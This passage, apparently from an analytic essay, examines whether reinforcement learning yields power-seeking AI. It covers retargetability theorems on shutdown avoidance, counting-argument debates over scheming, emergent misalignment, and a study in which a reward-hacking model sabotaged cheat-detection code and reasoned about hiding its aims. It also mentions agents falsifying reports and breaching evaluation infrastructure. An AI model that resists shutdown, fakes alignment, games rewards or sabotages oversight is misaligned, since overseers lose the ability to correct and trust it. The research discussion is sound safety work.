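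Training can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while lowering the share of problems it solves given many attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, and training raises this to 90% for one and lowers it to 0 for the other. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 1% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 92% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves 50%.

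Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They used another language model to check the reasoning and counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

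Lucky answers probably don't explain everything, though. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the hardest problems that the base model solved on one benchmark, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models with their base models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, a related model answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, the trained model kept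 its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

Even if the sceptics are right that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the base model can already do, that would offer little reassurance about power-seeking. A deployed agent usually gets one attempt, so the risk depends on how often it chooses a power-seeking strategy the first time. If training makes a strategy that the base model used once in a thousand attempts the usual one, it has drastically changed the agent's behaviour.

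Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that training can go further, in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on an old Flash game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters couldn't solve any of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a reward only for complete solutions didn't help, because every attempt scored zero and there was nothing to reinforce.

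Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit made the difference, so whether power-seeking strategies can emerge in the same way may depend on whether small gains in power increase the reward. They often could, because each extra permission or bit of computing time might make a task slightly easier, even if nobody designed the reward with that in mind. The five-step takeover is harder for training to find because its first four steps earn no reward.

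### Combining familiar steps into a new plan

A model may also know each step of a plan but be unable to combine the steps. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits and adding 3 to the first digit. Three small language models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw the two combined. None solved any held-out combined problems before reinforcement learning, and two of the three still solved none afterwards.

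The third model's accuracy rose from 0 to 48%. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, a success rate too low to show up in the test but high enough to get training started. A hundred worked examples of combined problems were enough for reinforcement learning to raise one of the failed models from 6% to 45% accuracy.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found similar results with arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning helped a model solve problems with three to five parts if it had seen examples with two parts, but not if it had seen only the separate skills. In another experiment, a model that had learned to solve problems both forwards and backwards learned which method suited which problem and got at least 95% right. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%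 and never discovered the other. The researchers note a tension with earlier work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which models learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning alone.

These results bear on the most important reply to the exploration objection, that a system may learn to plan in general from ordinary tasks and then use that ability to devise a strategy that training never rewarded. In *OMEGA* (2025), practising two mathematical skills separately seldom helped with problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found little or no benefit from practising skills separately when a task required switching between them.

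Training on compound tasks works much better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters solved 40% of three-part problems after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and 69% after training on two-part problems. Developers now train agents on long tasks with many kinds of steps, as the K2 team did with search, tool use and knowledge work, so today's agents are more like the model trained on two-part problems. They are also much larger than the models in these experiments, most of which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The failures to combine skills may therefore be weak evidence about the strongest systems.

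A system that can plan also needs far fewer attempts than blind trial and error would take. Suppose it still thinks of the right next step only 1% of the time, but can recognise that step as progress. It then needs about 100 ideas for each step, or 500 for the whole five-step plan. It can go through these ideas in its reasoning without carrying any of them out, so it can find the complete plan before any training update has reinforced it.

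Trained systems find strategies that their developers did not intend. Most of the known exploits, such as using a forbidden editing tool or falsifying a report, are short and bring a benefit within the episode, so one would expect them from reinforcement alone. The attempt to break into AISI's evaluation infrastructure is more suggestive of planning, because it involved an outside service and a target beyond the task. But one would need to know what the model's training had rewarded to tell whether it devised that plan or repeated something that had worked before.

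## The extension from optimal policies to retargetable decision-makers

An agent can be far from optimal and still choose between outcomes according to some goal. To cover such agents, Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 sequel drops two assumptions of the 2021 theorem: that the agent is optimal and that it can observe the full state of its environment. It replaces them with a condition called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing the goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

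### The definition and the theorem

Take a decision procedure that accepts a setting θ, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that it picks an outcome in the set A. A permutation φ reassigns the values in θ among the outcomes, and φθ is the new setting. The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single φ works for every θ in this sense:

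if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ)

Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which Pac-Man can end in one of three states: death, a cherry or an apple. If these are worth 10, 5 and 0 respectively, an agent that maximises value chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Of the six ways to assign the three values, which make up the orbit, two make death best and four make a fruit best.

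The general definition counts the ways of moving the choice. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if every orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns any setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new setting is always among those under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

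According to the theorem, every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A. To prove this, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. The n permutations turn them into kn settings that favour B, and the third condition rules out duplicates.

Without that condition, the counting argument can fail. Suppose Pac-Man's three end states (death, cherry and apple) have the values 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A contrived procedure could choose death when their values are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and a fruit otherwise. In each of these three cases, swapping death's value with either fruit's makes the procedure choose a fruit, so two permutations change the choice. But the six swaps produce only three distinct arrangements, so the procedure chooses a fruit in three arrangements and death in three, instead of favoring fruit 2 to 1.

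The second condition matters if developers would never use certain reward functions. If all the reward functions they consider give shutdown the highest value, every useful swap produces a reward function outside that set, and the theorem does not apply.

A larger n also does not make the majorities easier to combine. Three options can form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one, as in Condorcet's voting paradox.

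### A satisficer with four end states

A satisficer is an agent that looks for a good enough option. Turner and Tadepalli's version chooses at random among all options whose value reaches a threshold.

Suppose such an agent can choose between shutdown and three other end states, with the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order and a threshold of 2. Two end states always meet the threshold. Shutdown is one of them in 12 of the 24 arrangements, and the agent then picks it half the time, so shutdown and avoiding it are equally likely. In the other 12, the agent never picks shutdown. If the threshold falls to 1, shutdown qualifies in 18 arrangements, but the agent then picks it only a third of the time, so avoiding it is more likely in all 24.

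Averaged over the 24 arrangements, this satisficer avoids shutdown 75% of the time, the same as an agent that always chooses the best option, so having a more modest aim does not make shutdown avoidance less likely here.

The proof for optimal agents swaps the rewards of a small set of outcomes with those of its copy in a larger set. It also works for a satisficer, because it doesn't require the agent to choose the best option. It uses only two facts, which are also true of a satisficer. The agent's choice depends on the outcomes' values and not on which outcome has which value, and the agent is at least as likely to choose from a whole set as from part of it.

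However, the copy must still be exact, and the swap must leave the full list of available outcomes unchanged. The building where a running robot slips 1% of the time is therefore still a counterexample.

### Which procedures the theorem covers

The same argument works for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for several kinds of agent besides satisficers:

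- Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose an option of value v with a probability proportional to exp(v/T). The temperature T sets how random the choice is.
- Agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of them.
- Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best 10%. The proof assumes that all options are equally likely before this selection.
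- Agents that minimise utility.

Here is how often each would choose shutdown in the example with four end states, depending on the value of shutdown. The last column gives the number of arrangements in which avoiding shutdown is more likely, then the number in which shutdown is more likely.

| Procedure | Worth 3 | Worth 2 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18 to 6 |
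| Satisficer with threshold 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 12 to 0 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 12 to 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 18 to 6 |
| Best of two random draws | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% | 24 to 0 |
| Minimiser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 18 to 6 |

Every row averages 25%, because a procedure that ignores labels must treat the four end states equally over the whole orbit. Even an agent that wants the worst possible outcome usually has to stay on to reach it. The result therefore follows from the number of outcomes on each side and has little to do with rationality. This makes it very general, but also open to the earlier objections about how to count a model's states.

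These agents are also more capable than they look, because each one picks an outcome and then brings it about. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A Pac-Man agent that presses random buttons soon dies, while one that picks a random final screen and knows how to reach it usually has to survive for a while. The theorem covers agents that choose badly among the outcomes they can reach, but the sizes of the two sets still depend on what the agents can do.

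Not every procedure is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" procedure that always makes the same choice, whatever the setting. Turner has also given a more practical example, a system that learns only to imitate people. Such a system has no utility function to permute, and it is biased towards what people already do.

### Montezuma's Revenge

To show how the theorem might apply to learning, Turner and Tadepalli analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for reinforcement learning.

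Turner and Tadepalli start with the game's first move, when the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Each action has a fixed reward, and a simple algorithm has 100 trials to find the best one. It mostly repeats the action that has worked best so far, occasionally tries another, and at the end keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. If it explores 10% of the time, it has at least a 92% chance of finding the best action. They prove that this algorithm is fourfold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions. The result covers actual learning, but only in a one-step problem with a separate estimate for each action.

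It also shows why it matters what the rewards apply to. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If the rewards apply to individual actions, the agent will usually choose one of the other four actions and die. If they apply to later outcomes, most reward functions favour going down, because the player has to be alive to reach most of those outcomes.

The main question is whether the agent leaves the first room. In one version, the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. The agent can reach far more final screens by leaving, so an agent that maximises this reward leaves for the great majority of reward functions. But with five possible actions at each of 1,000 steps, there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ action sequences, and no real agent could compare them all.

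Turner and Tadepalli therefore turn to reinforcement learning with a much simpler reward, a fixed amount for each type of item in the player's inventory at the end. The setting θ now consists of four numbers, the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet. The first room contains only a key. If all four values are positive, at least three times as many arrangements of them would lead a reward-maximising agent to leave the room as to stay.

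For an algorithm that has to learn how to play, the answer depends on how well it explores. They discuss three cases.

| Algorithm | Ability to explore | Retargetable away from the first room? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, a 2015 version of Q-learning with a neural network | never gets the first key | no | a published score of zero |
| A hypothetical algorithm | can explore three more rooms | yes | assumed ability |
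| Go-Explore, a later method built for exploration | can probably explore the whole level | yes, more strongly | informal argument |

DQN never collects an item, so it never receives a reward, and changing the items' values cannot change what it learns. The hypothetical algorithm can finish with nothing, a key, a sword, or both. According to Turner and Tadepalli, it stays in the first room only if a key is worth more than a sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave. This example is odd because an agent that can carry both items earns more by leaving the room, whichever item is worth more, as long as both values are positive.

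Turner and Tadepalli did not train any of these algorithms. Their argument about DQN relies on other researchers' experiments, and their arguments about the other two rely on what an algorithm with certain abilities would do. Turner and Tadepalli also exclude reward functions that give the same reward everywhere, because without any reward signal the network's built-in biases would keep the agent in the room.

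Researchers could test the prediction directly by training an algorithm several times for each of the 24 arrangements of four item values and counting how often it leaves. Turner has proposed a similar test in Minecraft, where researchers would reward agents for ending up in different regions of the game's enormous map. Poorly trained agents would wander near the start. If the theory is right, well-trained agents would mostly begin the same way whatever their destination, for example by quickly taming a horse.

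### Many training runs or one agent

Turner and Tadepalli use "retargetable" to describe training processes and "power-seeking" to describe trained policies. For a training process, p(A | θ) is the probability of outcome A over all the policies that the process might produce with setting θ. The theorem compares this probability across every setting in an orbit, so it describes a large collection of possible training runs, while a developer deploys the product of only one.

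markov (2023), in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, announced a set of explanatory articles, including one on the power-seeking theorems, and a long exchange followed. A commenter called CarolusRenniusVitellius objected that the theorems are weaker than they first seem, because they show that agents selected from an ensemble in a certain way will tend to seek power, but developers don't pick reward functions at random. Training on human feedback, for example, is meant to focus on the small part of the space that people like.

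The commenter gave the example of a game of up to a million steps in which the agent can quit at any step. Each possible reward function gives reward only for quitting at one particular step. At the first step, continuing is optimal under 999,999 of the million reward functions. This majority doesn't prevent a developer from getting an agent that quits at step 436, because the developer can specify the reward function for that step.

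Jannes Elstner, who wrote the explanatory article, replied that θ belongs to the training procedure, not the agent. He agreed with the main objection as it applies to Turner's own work. Both thought that later research on goals consistent with training comes closer to a claim about individual agents.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how human override affects an agent's plans, likewise describes the theorem's results as tendencies across possible goals, "not facts about any fixed agent". Thorstad made the same point about the original theorem and expects many of his remarks to apply to later theorems such as this one.

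The objection is correct, and extending the theorems from optimal to retargetable agents does not answer it, because Turner and Tadepalli widened the range of decision procedures but kept the same way of counting goals. Turner has suggested reading the count as a warning to developers that the more ways there are to get a design wrong, the more likely it is that somebody has done so.

### Networks and relabelled rewards

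A learner that keeps a separate table entry for each outcome, and tries all outcomes equally often, starts with no bias toward any of them, so if two outcomes swap rewards, its behaviour swaps too. A neural network differs because its architecture and starting weights make some behaviour easier to learn, and permuting the rewards changes neither.

Suppose a network starts out accepting shutdown in 97% of episodes and reaching each of three other end states in 1%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it explores at these rates throughout training and then settles on the best end state it has reached. The four end states again have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in some order.

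| Training episodes | Arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown | Arrangements that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 24 |
| 50 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 6 |

After 10 episodes, the network has probably reached only shutdown, so it accepts shutdown whatever the rewards are. After 1,000, it has almost certainly reached all four end states, and the starting bias no longer matters. The majority reverses even though the environment and reward functions are the same in every row.

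A bias of this kind defeats the theorem only if it is strong enough to keep the most likely choice the same when the values are swapped. Suppose a learner gets the key 95% of the time when the key is worth most, but gets the sword only 80% of the time when the sword is. The theorem still applies, because swapping the values changes the most likely choice, and the definition does not require the outcomes to mirror each other perfectly. CarolusRenniusVitellius thought that any real bias of this kind would stop the theorem from applying, which is too strong.

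In language-model training, a bias can persist however long training lasts. When training penalises departures from the reference model, the optimal policy is Boltzmann-rational at temperature β, except that each response's weight is multiplied by its probability under the reference model. If the reference model accepts shutdown 97% of the time and chooses each of the three alternatives 1% of the time, then at β = 1 the optimal policy favours shutdown in all 24 arrangements. At β = 0.2 it favours avoiding shutdown in 18 of them. A strong penalty can therefore make training much less retargetable. Recent training has reduced this penalty, which tends to make it more retargetable.

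The theorem does not assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to partially observable problems with infinitely many states. They speculated that it might also extend to other kinds of machine learning, but did not show how.

### The argument from usefulness

Turner and Tadepalli's best defence is that people want training methods to be retargetable. A method that could only produce room-cleaning robots would be of little use. Developers want to specify a different task and get an agent that does it, so better methods should be more retargetable. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that the agents of the time seemed safe because they could not learn the complicated actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes, not because optimal policies lack a tendency to stay on. Agents have since become much more capable, so this limitation is less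 reassuring than it was.

The defence works for retargetability in general, but the theorem requires retargetability between two particular sets of outcomes. A coding agent may be easy to redirect from one bug to another, but if it could fix either bug in an uninterrupted session, that doesn't tell us whether changing its reward would move it from accepting shutdown to resisting it. The argument is stronger for long tasks during which someone might try to switch the agent off. A robot can't mop the floor or fetch the post while it is off, so a method that can train it for either task can also reward it for staying on.

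Avoiding deactivation is not always a problem. Turner and Tadepalli remark that people would want a map-making robot to avoid being deactivated. They list three situations in which their results are not worrying or do not apply: the AI shares human interests, its decisions are not retargetable, or its decisions are retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. They add that the last kind of agent would probably be less useful.

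Turner had mixed views of the paper even when he announced it. He thought it identified the mechanism behind the original theorem, and he called the theory "beautiful". He also considered it better than the 2021 paper for explaining the risk to other machine learning researchers, because it had a chance of applying to realistic agents. But he was already more excited about shard theory, an account of how training might give a network many context-dependent drives instead of a single goal. He thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided, and whenever he imagined posting the paper, he felt that sharing it would "just make it worse".

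## Whether "most reward functions" describes the goals AI systems get

Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, although they concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others. In their discussion, they say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in the environments they describe. They acknowledge that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply in a single sentence that it may still be hard to specify a rearrangement that does not favour harmful power-seeking.

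That answer is a claim about designers and training, and the proofs do not bear on it.

### How unequal the weights would have to be

In the choice between shutdown and three other end states, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour avoiding shutdown and 6 favour accepting it. Suppose one of the 6 is on average w times as likely to become an agent's goal as one of the 18. The probability that the agent's goal favours shutdown is then 6w/(6w + 18), or w/(w + 3).

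| w | Probability that the goal favours shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 297 | 99% |

A weight ratio of three is enough to make the odds even. With n other end states the ratio has to be n, so a world with a million of them requires a ratio of a million. Weights can differ by that much. If every extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, a goal that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. The weights can also favour the majority, as in the first row.

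Critics of counting all reward functions equally rely on three facts: people design rewards for a purpose, language models are first trained on human writing, and gradient descent reaches some functions far more easily than others. The dispute is about which goals these facts make more likely, and by how much.

### Rewards that somebody chose

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper that preceded his 2026 critique, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorem assumes only that an agent has some reward function, and nothing about how designers choose it. He argues that we want to know what is likely given the choices designers will actually make, and that a result about agents designed without any judgement shows at most that designers should use judgement. Choosing well may be difficult, but Thorstad thinks that claim needs its own argument.

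There is some evidence for the difficulty. Thorstad himself mentions an agent that was rewarded for leaving few dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. But mistakes like this are not random draws from an orbit, because the mistaken reward agrees with the intended one almost everywhere. The two differ only when tomatoes look watered but aren't, or the reverse.

Thorstad also argues that crude rewards are a poor guide to systems that understand instructions. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows understanding, but a system can understand moral reasons without being motivated by them. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise, for example,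 had just generated reasoning about how seriously OpenAI's leadership took broken commitments.

The rewards that designers choose may favour staying on even more often than 18 times in 24, because a robot can't do most useful tasks while it is off. Designers can offset this by rewarding compliance with the off switch, but they have to think of it and get it right.

### Rewards built from features

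Turner took up the problem of realistic rewards himself. Pac-Man scores points for eating dots, and a football program scores them for touchdowns. Most rearrangements of such a reward would assign high and low numbers to individual states without any simple rule, and nobody could specify a separate number for each of a trillion states. He therefore considered rewards that depend on a few observable features:

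R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + …

Here f₁(s) is the amount of the first feature in state s, and α₁ is the weight the designer gives that feature. He permuted the weights of features instead of the rewards of states.

This can make a large difference. Suppose the three end states other than shutdown are a clean floor, a sorted mailbag and a full water tank. Each has one feature of its own. Shutdown has none of these features, so its reward is always 0.

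| The three weights | Arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown | Arrangements that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 6 | 0 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0 | 6 |

If any weight is positive, every arrangement favours staying on. If all are negative, every arrangement favours shutdown, so the claim that most members of every orbit favour avoiding shutdown is false. The proof fails because it requires swapping shutdown with another end state, and exchanging weights cannot give shutdown a feature it lacks. Adding a fourth feature, "the robot is off", restores the original count of 18 to 6 when the four weights are all different. But that count relies on a weight on being off being interchangeable with a weight on clean floors, and designers have no reason to treat them that way.

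Turner gives a sufficient condition for the symmetry to survive. The condition is that relabelling the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabelling those. In one of his grids, the theorem's guarantee is stronger when the reward depends only on the shape under the agent. Going left offers a triangle, while going right offers a circle or a star, so the guaranteed share of weightings that favour going right rises from one half to two thirds.

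The symmetry fails in another grid, where the reward depends on the agent's coordinates. These are negative or zero on the left and positive or zero on the right. If both coordinates have a weight of −1, the agent goes left, and it still goes left after the weights are swapped because they are equal.

Turner applied the same reasoning informally to the strategy game StarCraft II, using a reward that adds up the weighted resources an agent has left at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, well-trained agents gather as much of it as they can. If all the weights are negative, they get rid of their resources and have no incentive to avoid losing. A reader pointed out that an agent with a large stock might still attack its opponent first so that it could dispose of the stock undisturbed. Turner agreed that one has to look at the particular game.

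Turner found that instrumental convergence vanishes for optimal agents when goals can depend on what the agent itself does. For every goal that favours the actions leading to survival, another favours the actions leading to death, so the two kinds are equally numerous. Convergence is strong when goals can depend only on the history of what the agent observes, and moderate when rewards are attached to states. The size of the majority favouring survival therefore depends on which goals are counted. Developers try to train many goals about a system's own actions into language models, such as refusing to lie whatever the consequences.

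Turner still thought that people's methods for specifying objectives were expressive enough to meet the theorem's condition where it matters. He may not need that expressiveness for ordinary tasks, since a single positive weight was enough in the clean-floor example.

### Motivational inertness

A second objection from Thorstad would apply even if everyone agreed on how to count. It builds on his example of an agent that shuts itself down although most rearrangements of its values favour staying on. These are the agent's values for the eight states of the two-room environment, with shutdown first, then the starting state, the three states on the left and the three on the right:

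(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

These eight numbers have 1,680 arrangements. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is the best outcome in 321 of them, one of the rooms is better in 1,210, and shutdown ties with the best room in the remaining 149. But what the agent would do under another arrangement does not affect what it does under its own, and in this sense Thorstad calls the rearrangements "motivationally inert".

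He thinks the count makes most sense as a claim about luck, namely that an agent favouring shutdown could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements if its designers had trained it a little differently. To test this, he imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he asks whether different genes and a different upbringing could easily have swapped those values. Perhaps some people have had the swapped values, but he doesn't think he avoided them by luck.

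Adding more crimes does not change Thorstad's answer. If he values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at 1, −100, −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts make a crime the best choice. The same proportion makes shutdown worse than the best alternative when the choice is between shutdown and three other end states. Nobody would infer from this that Thorstad had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal.

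The example is a convincing objection to treating an orbit as a list of near misses. But it requires Thorstad to assume two things that the theorem doesn't model, that the agent has a decent capacity to learn values and that people have chosen its training environments reasonably well.

The analogy is weaker for shutdown than for robbery. Nearly every upbringing teaches people not to rob old ladies, but few teach them to be content with being switched off. Thorstad makes the choice easy because his agent's alternative to shutting down is disempowering humanity. For a robot that has mopped half a floor, the alternative is mopping the other half, and ordinary human values do not clearly favour shutting down.

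### The dispute over counting arguments

The most direct attack on this kind of inference came in a debate about scheming, which is deceptive alignment with the aim of gaining power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued that many long-term goals would lead a system to scheme, while a system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. By this argument, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

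In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems with 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get the 992 examples right, nearly all give wrong answers to almost everything else, and the share that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. By the counting argument's reasoning, the network should memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition, but such networks do generalise.

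Networks generalize even though they can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training from the same region of weights reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope criticize the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also doubt that a network has a separate "goal slot" whose contents training could change without making the rest of the system less capable. The theorem's swaps rely on a similar assumption.

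Evan Hubinger, who had made one of the best-known cases for deceptive alignment, replied that they should have counted programs or weight settings rather than functions, because many settings produce the same function. Suppose every program has 100 bits. A rule for addition takes 20 bits, and the other 80 can be anything. A table of memorised answers takes 60 bits, and the remaining 40 determine what the program outputs on new problems.

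| What one counts | Addition rule | Memorised table |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | up to about 1 trillion |
| Programs | about 1.2 trillion trillion | about 1 trillion |

Counting functions predicts memorisation, but a count of programs favours generalisation by a factor of about a trillion. So Hubinger is right that the parody's failure does not discredit every counting argument. Belrose answered that somebody would have to show that more weight settings correspond to schemers than to honest systems, which is an empirical claim and could easily be false. Turner complained that nobody could point him to a valid argument of this kind.

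Hubinger's reply also weighs against the theorem's equal count of the functions in an orbit. He thinks instrumental convergence is real evidence of danger, but says that one has to count algorithms and that counting functions is never sound.

Carlsmith defended a vaguer version of his argument. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that he recently chose golf over the cinema, though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't make us much more confident. Similarly, we may not be able to infer whether networks scheme from the fact that they generalise.

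This is a reasonable starting point, but Carlsmith accepts that knowing Bob's tastes would quickly override it. If each Mexican restaurant is ten times as likely to attract him as each Chinese one, he is equally likely to choose either cuisine.

Training tends to find some functions rather than others. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith discusses evidence that even before training, networks with random weights are more likely to compute simple functions, though he had not investigated it in depth. A schemer might benefit from this because its goal can be very simple, but it also has to work out how to behave in training, and Carlsmith thinks this extra work outweighs the benefit. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave further evidence from the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin, noting that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training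 episodes fixed the problem. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle, so the problem has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post accepts counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

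One reader replied to the post that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of counting, unless one builds in a lot of specific information. The author answered that most DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Training on human text also builds in a lot of specific information, so the likelihood of friendly goals depends on which goals that information favours.

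### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original model gave none, and about 6% of the time on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. The effect practically disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class.

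If the model's possible goals were as independent as the members of an orbit, writing bad code would be unrelated to opinions about slavery. In human text the two are connected, because people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to have other bad intentions. The security-class control supports this reading, since the code was the same and only the apparent intention differed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and explained it only loosely, by a "malicious persona". It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

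Pretraining on human text makes some goals much more likely than others, as Thorstad expects, but the characters it makes easy to learn include villains. The evidence therefore only partly supports the critics.

To get these percentages, researchers usually have a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Under the standard thresholds, described in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues object in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the resulting rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. They built a benchmark that tracks eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Across 8 open-weight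 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. A misalignment rate of 20% is therefore little guide to how many of the misaligned answers involve a wish for power.

The effect may also be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers again produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training settles on one lasting goal.

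### Cheating that spreads

Fine-tuning on sabotaged code is artificial, but developers do sometimes reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were exploitable. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores for other kinds of misconduct also rose, although the training did not reward that misconduct.

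When the researchers asked the finished model to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but much of its misconduct in agentic tasks remained.

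Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated nearly every time. The rewards were the same, so the reward function alone did not determine what the model became. As with the insecure code, the result depended on what the behavior meant in context.

This is the best evidence for Turner and colleagues' remark that harmless rewards are hard to specify. The designers wanted working code, made a common kind of mistake and got a model that sabotaged safety research. But it doesn't justify counting all reward functions equally, because the misconduct came from associations in human text, not from the number of possible goals. The researchers also taught the model how to cheat beforehand and chose environments that allowed it, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for normal training.

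### Training on written principles

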